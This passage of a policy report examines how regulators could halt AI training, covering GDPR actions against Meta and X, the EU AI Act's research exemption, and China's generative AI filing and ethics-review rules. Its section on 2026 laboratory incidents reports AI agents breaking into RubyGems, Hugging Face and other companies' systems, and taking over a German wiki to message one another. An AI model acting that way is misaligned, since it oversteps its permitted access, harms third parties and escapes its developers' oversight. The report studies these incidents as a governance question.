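Article 2(8) requires exempt research and development to comply with other EU law. The most useful such law for stopping a training run is probably the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about identifiable people. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two exceptions. Training data for large language models usually contains personal data, such as names in news articles and social media posts, so the GDPR can apply from the start of training, even if the company never releases the model.

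Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national data protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Processing includes collecting personal data, storing it and using it to train a model. A company that ignores such an order can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. For many American technology companies, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. In urgent cases, another country's authority can order provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months.

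Meta planned to start training its models in June 2024 on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It relied on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent but obliges the company to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. The privacy organisation noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. After intensive talks with the Irish regulator, Meta announced on 14 June, before training had begun, that it would pause the plan.

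X was already using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing, under a provision of Irish law it had never used. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September X made that commitment permanent, and the regulator ended the case.

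Neither case ended in a formal ban under Article 58(2)(f), but both are good evidence that a European authority can interrupt training within weeks with a credible threat. The AI Act's process for mitigation measures is likely to be much slower. Both companies had their European headquarters in Dublin and millions of European users, which made the threat hard to ignore.

However, they stopped only the use of particular data. Meta could continue to train on other material, and X could keep developing Grok without the posts covered by its undertaking. European posts were only part of the companies' data, so neither had to abandon its model. A ban would have a greater effect if personal data were spread throughout the training set and the company could not separate it out. The company might then have to stop the training run, at least until it had filtered the data.

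In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, issued an opinion at the Irish regulator's request. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify training in some cases. It also said that if a company has trained a model unlawfully, an authority may be able to order the company to erase part or all of the dataset or, if proportionate, the model itself. That remedy would also apply to a model in internal use.

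Meta went ahead in 2025 after giving users more notice and a simpler way to object, and adding measures to remove identifying details from the data. The Irish regulator noted these improvements in May and did not block the plan. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, but the court refused, and Meta began training on 27 May. The new model was presumably more capable than the one Meta had put on hold a year earlier, but the regulator's objection had been to the treatment of people's data, and Meta had done enough about that to proceed.

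X received more scrutiny. In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In February 2026 it opened a second inquiry into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok. The second inquiry concerns a serious harm from an AI system, but its legal basis is again that the system processed those people's data. Opening an inquiry does not itself stop training.

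The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, subject to safeguards. The change would make it harder to object to training on personal data in itself, but an authority could still act against a company that ignored the safeguards.

The GDPR takes risk into account, but only risk that comes from processing personal data. A hospital that trains a small, harmless model on patients' records without a legal basis could face a ban. If a developer trains a model to find weaknesses in software, using code and artificial exercises with nearly all personal data removed, the regulator would have few grounds to object, even if the model could disable a power grid. Much of the reinforcement learning that makes models better at programming uses this kind of material.

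The same limit applies to internal deployment. An authority could stop a company from running an agent over its Irish employees' emails, but not from using it on code. And if a developer has no establishment in the Union, the authorities have the same difficulty as the Commission in enforcing their orders abroad. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from internet photographs, has largely ignored fines and data deletion orders from several European authorities.

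## How the 2026 laboratory incidents tested the EU rules

In 2026, AI models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. The AI Act exempts much of this kind of work before release. Most of the incidents became public within a few weeks of 2 August, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. By early December, the Commission had sent questions and was considering formal investigations, but it had not publicly asked any company to stop training or using a model. The companies voluntarily halted some work.

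### Released, internal or in training

The exemption fits the earliest case best. In May, OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language. The registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its agents' role in September but said they had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It added that it was still investigating how its agents behave during training. Soares describes models that escaped from testing. On either account, the agents were part of OpenAI's development work, not a product supplied to customers.

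The July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is harder to classify. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the research model with the broadest confirmed role as a pre-release model that it did not intend to deploy publicly. But OpenAI also confirmed that a second model, its flagship Sol, took part, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

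If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption for work before release did not cover it, and OpenAI had a provider's duties even during an internal test. The research model is a harder case for the Commission, which would have to show that the model shared a pre-training run with one on the market, that staff in the EU were using it, or that the duties apply even to a model the company never planned to sell.

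Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some Claude models had got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had done much the same to three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares. All of these models were being tested at the time, but Claude and Gemini are families of models, so the names don't show whether these particular models were already on sale.

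Their status matters as much as Sol's, but in September the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The companies could also point out that the Commission gained the power to impose fines only on 2 August, after OpenAI's two incidents and Anthropic's had all happened. EU law does not normally allow a penalty for conduct that carried none at the time. The Commission could answer that the underlying failure, such as a poor risk assessment, continued after that date. It can also fine a provider for a misleading answer to questions it asks now, regardless of what happened in May.

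### What the companies reported

According to Foo, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of two of the incidents before going public. OpenAI also notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion, as the Act requires for serious incidents.

OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office. Independent security researchers revealed it in September, four months after it happened. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv and Soares both write that the Act required one. As reported, the spokesperson did not clearly say so, and Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI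 says it could not confirm the researchers' claim that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident. In the spring, the company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts on it, using it as a message board. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The first account is probably right, since it rests on a named official and Euractiv mentions the wiki only in passing. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed the report, so it may have come months late.

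The wiki also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a serious incident. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but an abandoned website full of agents' messages fits neither category well, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. OpenAI had treated it as misalignment rather than a security incident, meaning that the models had acted in ways the company did not intend. The company said there was not yet "a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (Euronews, 2026), and on 16 September it announced an internal framework for faster disclosure.

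Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion but may not require reports of future incidents. Part of the reason is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers a malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that damages a company's servers might qualify as harm to property. An agent that gets into a network, looks around and leaves probably would not qualify, even if it could have done far more damage. The definition depends on the harm done, but a regulator may learn just as much about the model from a near miss.

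The Code and the Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company that has not signed the Code could take the narrower view. A developer that never means to release its model could say it has nothing to report.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later concluded that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, around the time of the RubyGems incident or before. If OpenAI had recognised the problem and reported it in May, the AI Office would have had about two months' warning and, even without formal powers, could have pressed OpenAI about its testing.

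US transparency laws would not have covered these events either, according to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, quoted in Fortune (2026). The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may prove as useful as the reporting duty because outsiders uncovered the May incident.

### From questionnaires to a possible investigation

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

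Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests on 26 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. She said it had also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

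Virkkunen named no companies in August. She said that not every provider had received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed officials in July, so one or both may have received no safety questions in that first round.

Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in October. On the 9th, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), an item from the news agency dpa-AFX, reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the cyberattacks. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen had said this in an interview and added that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the requests as an investigation of the incidents.

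It is unclear whether these requests were new. Speaking in Dublin, Virkkunen said they addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", almost exactly as she had described the August questions, so she may have been naming two of the companies that received those. However, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says Euronews reported that the requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three breaches, and that the AI Office sent them after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

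Later accounts make separate requests much more likely. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October and says the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are much more specific than the ones in August, and may have been part of the October requests or of another round in November.

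According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So more than three months after the first requests, the Commission had not announced a decision to evaluate either company's models or to request measures from either company.

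Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument could avoid the research exemption, because the Commission would be objecting to how the company handled the risks, not to the research. But it assumes that the duty to assess risk applies to internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether it does.

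A fine based on this theory would give a court its first chance to decide whether the Act covers unreleased models. If the Commission won, it would have a much stronger basis for questioning companies and evaluating models before release, but it would not gain the power to halt training. Even the strongest measures Regnier named on 11 September were market measures. According to Cornelißen, he said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

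### Staff and political backing

Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models when the Commission's powers began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, in which she said that the AI Office had over 40 people in its AI safety unit and that most of its staff had technical backgrounds. Even the higher figure is only slightly more than one person for each company that received a request in August, though most of those companies do not make frontier models.

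Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office's powers are sufficient, but he told Soares that it still needs "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately". He wants clearer rules that discourage corporate irresponsibility, backed by fines large enough to deter it, but does not want to ban research.

Benifei is probably right about models on the market, where the Commission's powers are clear and the main difficulty is using them quickly enough. He describes restriction and recall as measures for models "placed on the EU market" and does not claim that the Commission can use its powers to halt a training run. More evaluators could shorten an investigation by weeks and might notice a dangerous project earlier, but they could not settle whether the Act applies to a model that a company has not released.

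Market restrictions may not prevent the next incident, even for released models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and is using another. He would like regulators to clarify what mitigation they can require, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the problem. Such limits would have been a sensible response to all of these incidents.

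An open letter from several civil society groups, which Uuk's newsletter summarises, calls on the Commission to use the full range of its existing powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also asks the EU to develop the capacity to check companies' reported computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties rely heavily on the companies' own declarations. This second request seems more important for anyone who wants to halt a training run, because an official who cannot check a company's compute figures would not know how far the run has progressed.

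The Commission sees no need for new powers. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, when asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that month that she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss pacing the technology. Her attempt to get companies to agree to slow down suggests that the Commission does not expect to order them to do so.

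### Pauses that the companies chose

By 28 July, OpenAI had deactivated the research model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion and restricted it to limited research access, according to Malwarebytes. This halted internal use days before the Commission had any power to request a halt. Longer pauses followed. Axios reported the first in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), OpenAI described the second in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and Amodei announced Anthropic's in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

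| Date | What the company halted or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days |
| Announced 30 November | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI stopped work in September because a research model had gained limited internet access. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Commission asked for any of the pauses. OpenAI announced its August pause six days before the first formal requests went out. The Commission's public warnings may have added to the pressure by September, but OpenAI already had a reason to stop.

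The pauses show that a large developer can interrupt its most important training and resume it later, which weakens any claim that a temporary halt would be technically impossible or ruinous. They are weaker evidence of what a compulsory halt would cost, because each company chose its own timing and scope. Anthropic, for example, delayed a run it had not yet started and continued its smaller-scale research. An order that stopped a run midway, with customers waiting for the model and a competitor close behind, could cost much more.

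Stopping a model is also becoming technically easier. OpenAI told two members of the US Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web (2026). By November it had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, though the order would come from inside the company. If the Commission ever persuaded OpenAI to halt a model, the company could do so very quickly.

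The events of 2026 provide the most evidence on notice, one of the four questions about any power to halt. The Commission heard early about Hugging Face and Anthropic's breaches but learned of RubyGems far too late to act on it. Coverage is still in dispute. The Commission has not tried to order a stop, so nobody knows whether a court would uphold such an order or whether an American company would obey it. This does not show that the Commission lacks the power, since a regulator with new powers and a small staff would probably start by asking questions anyway.

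The incidents give some indication of how quickly the Commission acts. The slower training run in the earlier example, on 10,000 chips, took 104 days. If a company had started such a run on 24 August, when the Commission sent its first requests, it would have been within days of finishing when the spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were still assessing the replies. OpenAI's September pause, by contrast, lasted only 11 days. The Commission was not trying to stop a run, however, and could presumably move faster in an emergency.

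OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. An outside authority would need detailed records to make that judgement, and OpenAI's September letter to Congress did not include the logs of the July incident. The Commission could demand such records, but OpenAI could reply that the Commission has no right to request records about a research model the company never intended to release.

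## China's generative AI measures and the exemption for non-public development

Lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer never releases. China's Interim Measures are much clearer on this point, because Article 2 expressly exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This exemption was added after the April 2023 draft, which mentioned research and development alongside services and contained no exemptions.

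### From the draft to the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft measures on 11 April 2023. The draft applied to researching, developing and using generative AI products as well as to serving the public, according to the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. On that wording, the rules would have covered a laboratory that trained a model without releasing it. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a Japanese study of how China balances regulation and innovation, also describes the draft as covering everything from development to service.

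The Chinese sentence is ambiguous, though. It has no "and" between its two halves, so it could also refer to people who develop or use generative AI products to serve the public. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) translates it roughly that way. If that reading is right, the draft never covered purely internal work, and the later exemption only made this explicit.

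Other parts of the draft fit the narrower reading better. It imposed the training-data duties on "providers", meaning those who use generative AI to offer services such as chat. The harshest order authorities could issue was to suspend or terminate those services. So even the stricter version gave them no express power to stop a training run.

The table shows the main changes between the two texts.

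| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Arguably all development and use, as well as public services | Services to the public in mainland China |
| Work that never reaches the public | No exemption | Exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
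| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, with no express deadline |
| Retraining after unlawful output | Within three months | No deadline |
| Penalties where other laws provide none | Suspension or termination of the service, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension of the service, without a fine |

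In its official questions and answers on the final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China says the Measures govern generative AI services. It says they were prompted by false information, violations of people's rights over their personal information, threats to data security, and bias and discrimination. Most of these harms reach people through a model's output, so a regulator concerned with them has little reason to supervise a model that is not offered to the public. The list does not include an agent breaking into a hospital's network from inside a laboratory, which could cause harm without any public release.

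Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* linked the narrower scope to the government's wish to support the technology, as it was ending a long crackdown on technology companies and wanted their help with a slow economic recovery. Duan and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, add that the exemption greatly reduces the burden on companies developing models and reassures businesses that want to use AI internally. They discuss the support for domestic development in the context of American efforts to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

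The internet regulator drafted the rules alone but issued the final version with six other bodies, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry. The final version also added the law on scientific and technological progress to its legal basis, alongside the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, Jia and Wang (2023) interpreted these changes as reflecting a wish to avoid stifling innovation.

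PwC offers another explanation for the exemption. Since Article 2 names particular kinds of organisation, such as industry associations and research institutions, PwC suspects that the authorities wanted to leave room for separate rules on them. It also finds the wording imprecise, because a service that does not reach the public falls outside the Measures whoever provides it. That seems right, and it makes the exemption partly redundant.

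### Who counts as the public

The Measures do not define "the public", and most of the available guidance comes from law firms. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), an early analysis of the filing and assessment rules for Han Kun, discusses several doubtful cases.

Use inside a company is the clearest case. In *企业使用者视角下*, a guide for businesses from the same firm, Li Jun (2025) distinguishes closed internal use from services for "unspecified" members of the public, especially consumers. Those public services usually need algorithm filing and a security assessment. The word "unspecified" should help large employers, because even a workforce of 100,000 is a defined group. The use stops being internal if the model starts answering customers' complaints directly.

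Whether the measures cover business-to-business access depends on what the customer does with the model. A bank that uses a supplier's model to summarise its own files provides nothing to the public, but if it connects the same model to its customer helpline, Xie and Zhao think the authorities would quite likely treat that as a public service. Li recommends looking at the audience, the method of delivery and how far the output could spread.

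This is difficult for the supplier, which may not know what its customers are doing. PwC thinks the final text covers only companies that serve the public directly. But Article 22 counts companies that provide services through a programming interface as providers, and Xie and Zhao expect the filing and assessment rules to apply to suppliers of underlying models as well. Even if the measures don't cover a supplier, it might still have to file under China's separate rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images, voices and video. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) write in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that those rules require both service providers and technical supporters to file if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

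It is less certain that the exemption covers testing with invited users. Xie and Zhao warn that neither a closed test nor a public test for selected users is automatically exempt, particularly once the number of testers reaches a certain size, which they don't specify. Fifty outside experts looking for security flaws probably wouldn't count as the public, but 50,000 people from a waiting list probably would. A 2017 draft rule from the industry ministry classified pilots and commercial trials of new internet services as launches to the public. The rule apparently never took effect, but officials might view a large test the same way.

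The Measures do not mention open-weight release, where a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer gives people the means to generate content but doesn't run a service for them, so on a strict reading the Measures apply only when somebody uses the weights to offer a service. Li Jiaying and Xu Rongyuan's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题* discusses organisations that run models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on their own computers. It places the filing and assessment duties on providers of services that could influence or mobilise the public, which suggests that the operator of such a service has to file even if someone else made the model.

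Their article is advice for users, so it is only indirect evidence about developers. An official could also argue that a download is one of the "other means" of providing a service in Article 22. The question makes little practical difference to a developer that also runs a public chatbot in China, since it has to file for the chatbot anyway. It matters more to an authority that wants to stop a model's use, because suspending a service does not recover weights that people have already downloaded.

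Because the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, a Chinese developer could sell access to millions of people abroad and still rely on the exemption.

### What providers must do

Some duties on providers concern model training. Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information unless another law allows its use. When staff label data by hand during development, Article 8 requires providers to set clear rules, train the staff and spot-check their work. Article 4 also requires providers to take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms and select training data.

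A company that plans a public launch has to consider these rules before it starts training, since it may be unable to remove unlawful material from a finished model. But it becomes a provider only by offering a service, which raises much the same timing difficulty as in the EU. The Measures also set no limit on computing power and do not require tests for dangerous capabilities, so a provider could meet all these duties and still build a model that is very good at hacking.

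A national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, adds some detail to the measures. It includes procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts, because developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

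Under Article 19, a provider under inspection must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithms work. AGORA's English translation omits "scale", which appears in the Chinese text in Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). The provider must also supply technical and data support. These powers are substantial, but they apply to inspections of generative AI services. An inspector could ask how a company built its public chatbot, but would have a much weaker basis for asking about a successor that only its researchers use.

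### Filing as a gate before release

Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Rules from 2018 list forums, chat groups, short video and livestreaming as examples. Xie and Zhao advise companies to read the phrase broadly, because a service may qualify just by being open to unspecified users or by letting people post and comment. Nearly any public chatbot seems to qualify under that reading.

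On paper, Article 17 only weakly restricts public release. Jia and Wang point out that the final text no longer explicitly requires companies to complete the procedures before serving the public. The algorithm rules Article 17 refers to even allow a provider to file within ten working days after its service starts.

In practice, regulators have built a stricter procedure on top of Article 17, usually called large-model filing. Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the city government, describes it as a filing for going online:

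1. The company obtains the form from the provincial internet regulator, assesses its own model and prepares test accounts.
2. The provincial regulator checks the documents and tests the model's safety.
3. The national regulator reviews the documents and the technology again, and issues a filing number if it is satisfied.

The file includes the security assessment, the rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also supplies some accounts with its additional content moderation switched on and some with it off, so officials can see how much of the model's good behaviour comes from the model itself and how much from the filters.

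If the model fails the provincial stage, the company has to revise its documents or "adjust the model's capabilities" and apply again. This is probably as far as the system reaches into a model's development. The regulator can require changes before a model is released, but a company that doesn't want to make them can keep the model in-house.

A lighter procedure, called registration, covers applications that only call a model that has already passed. Local regulators handle registration, and the company does not have to submit a security assessment.

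By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Applications already online should display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Filings grew by about two thirds in the next ten months, and registrations more than doubled.

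These figures count services, so they don't measure how many models Chinese companies have trained and kept to themselves. They do show that officials review a great many products. In Beijing, which had 216 filed models by February 2026, the average filing took two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The filing procedure doesn't require a company to pause training while it waits, so one with 100,000 chips could complete the earlier example's 10-day training run six times in those two months.

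### Suspension, and retraining as a remedy

Where other laws provide no penalty, authorities can do no more under Article 21 than suspend the service. The draft's maximum fine of about $14,000 would have been trivial for a large developer, but losing access to Chinese customers is far more serious.

The authorities do act against products. The first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin. Such campaigns also rely on rules other than the Interim Measures, so the figures are only a rough guide to how regulators use Article 21. Xie and Zhao report that a major app store also removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, because the apps lacked licences to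 operate in China.

None of these actions stops the underlying computation. Article 14 instead treats further training as part of the solution. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, make corrections through measures "such as model optimization training", and report the matter to the authorities.

If a chatbot gives users instructions that Chinese law prohibits, the company might block the answers, train the model to refuse similar requests and test it again. If it does too little, the authorities could order it to correct the problem and suspend the chatbot until it has done so. The company could still train the model during the suspension, and might well have to in order to restore the service.

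Retraining is not compulsory in every case. The words "such as" allow other corrections, and the final text dropped the draft's three-month deadline for preventing the same output. Still, Article 14 shows that the regulator can influence a model's weights after a public failure, which could occasionally interrupt training. If a provider were training an update to its chatbot on stolen personal data, an order to correct the breach of Article 7 might mean pausing until it had removed the data. This would resemble a European data protection order, since the company could resume with other material. It would be much harder to justify an order to stop training merely because the model was becoming too capable.

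### A frontier model that stays inside the company

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model with more than 10^25 operations. Its engineers use the model as a coding and research agent, and the company never offers it to anyone else.

The Interim Measures do not cover this work. Both the training and the internal use fit the exemption, however powerful the model is. (The exemption is only from these Measures, so ethics review and security laws may still apply.)

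The exemption is slightly less clear if the company also runs a public chatbot on an older model. Article 2 exempts organisations that "have not provided" generative AI services to the public, but this company has. Article 7 also regulates pre-training by "providers" without specifying which model. An official could combine these provisions to argue that the rules on training data also apply to the unreleased model. The argument is weak because the first paragraph of Article 2 limits the Measures to using the technology to provide services to the public. PwC also notes that work that does not serve the public is outside the Measures. Even if the argument succeeded, it would add only rules about data.

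The Measures also do not require the company to notify the authorities when it starts a large training run or when its staff begin using the internal model. The company's filing for its chatbot describes only the chatbot, so officials would have to learn about the internal model from the company, an employee or the press.

The authorities also could not order a halt under Article 21, because there is no service to suspend. They could not properly suspend the chatbot to stop work on a different model unless the chatbot itself broke the rules. But the same regulator decides whether the company's next product gets a filing number, so a company that wants one has good reason to listen to an informal request. That leverage is much weaker against a company with no plans to serve the Chinese public.

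The Interim Measures do not let Chinese authorities order the company to halt training or internal use, though they could readily enforce such an order because the company is in China. The European Commission, by contrast, arguably has powers over developers whose computers it cannot reach.

If the company opened its agent to 50,000 outside testers, however, the authorities could treat the test as a public service. They could then inspect it, demand a security assessment, and suspend it if the company refused to correct a breach. The company could comply by closing the test and restricting the agent to its own engineers, and the exemption would apply again.

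## Other Chinese powers over AI development

China's exemption for non-public development may matter less than its wording suggests, because it exempts developers only from the Interim Measures. The Hangzhou company that uses its frontier model only as an in-house coding and research agent still has its staff, chips and bank accounts within reach of the Chinese authorities. It must put ethically sensitive research through a review before starting. Officials can also require it to remove risks from its computers, which count as a network under the Cybersecurity Law, and from its training text, which counts as data under the Data Security Law. The company may also want subsidies and a filing number for its next chatbot, which would give officials further leverage. On this view, an official who wanted to stop the training run could find a legal ground or put informal pressure on the company.

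This is a largely accurate description of the state's leverage, but the legal texts support it less well because most of the powers in them depend on factors other than how capable or dangerous a model is.

### Ethics review before a project starts

In medicine, an ethics committee reviews and approves an experiment on patients before it begins. China extended ethics review to science and technology generally in trial measures that took effect on 1 December 2023, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures cover research and technology development that may pose ethical risks to, for example, life and health or public order. They list enterprises among the responsible bodies and apply regardless of public release, so they cover a company's pre-release research if it carries such risks.

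A company whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical areas must set up a committee of at least seven members, including some from other organisations. The project leader applies to the committee, which normally decides within 30 days by a two-thirds majority of the members present. An appendix lists seven kinds of research that also need a second review by outside experts. Four are biological or medical, such as altering human germ cells. The other three cover AI:

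- human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

Rules specifically for AI followed, and CSET has also translated the August 2025 draft. The industry ministry and nine other departments adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The new measures, still labelled "trial", were published and took effect on 2 April, according to the law firm Han Kun. In May the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported, so there is little evidence yet of how the measures work in practice.

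Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an unofficial translation of the measures. The list of AI activities that need a second review is almost unchanged. Applicants must describe the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, and include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Among other things, reviewers ask whether the system can cope with extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its operation. The measures set no computing threshold and do not require specific tests for hacking ability or for attempts to evade human control.

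It is unclear whether the Hangzhou model is on the list. The item on public opinion refers to what a model can do, and almost any large language model can write persuasive posts in unlimited numbers, so a literal reading would include most frontier models, released or not. The company would argue that a coding agent with no audience does not mobilise anyone. Whether the item on autonomous systems applies depends on the setting. An agent that runs experiments on the company's cluster makes many decisions by itself, but the drafters were probably thinking of systems such as vehicles and medical equipment.

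If an unreleased model is on the list, it may face a stricter review than a public chatbot. Under Article 26 of the 2026 measures, the second review may be unnecessary if an activity already goes through a procedure, such as generative AI filing, that includes ethical requirements. A company can't rely on filing to avoid the second review for a model it never files. The Interim Measures, by contrast, exempt unreleased models altogether.

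### Who can stop a project

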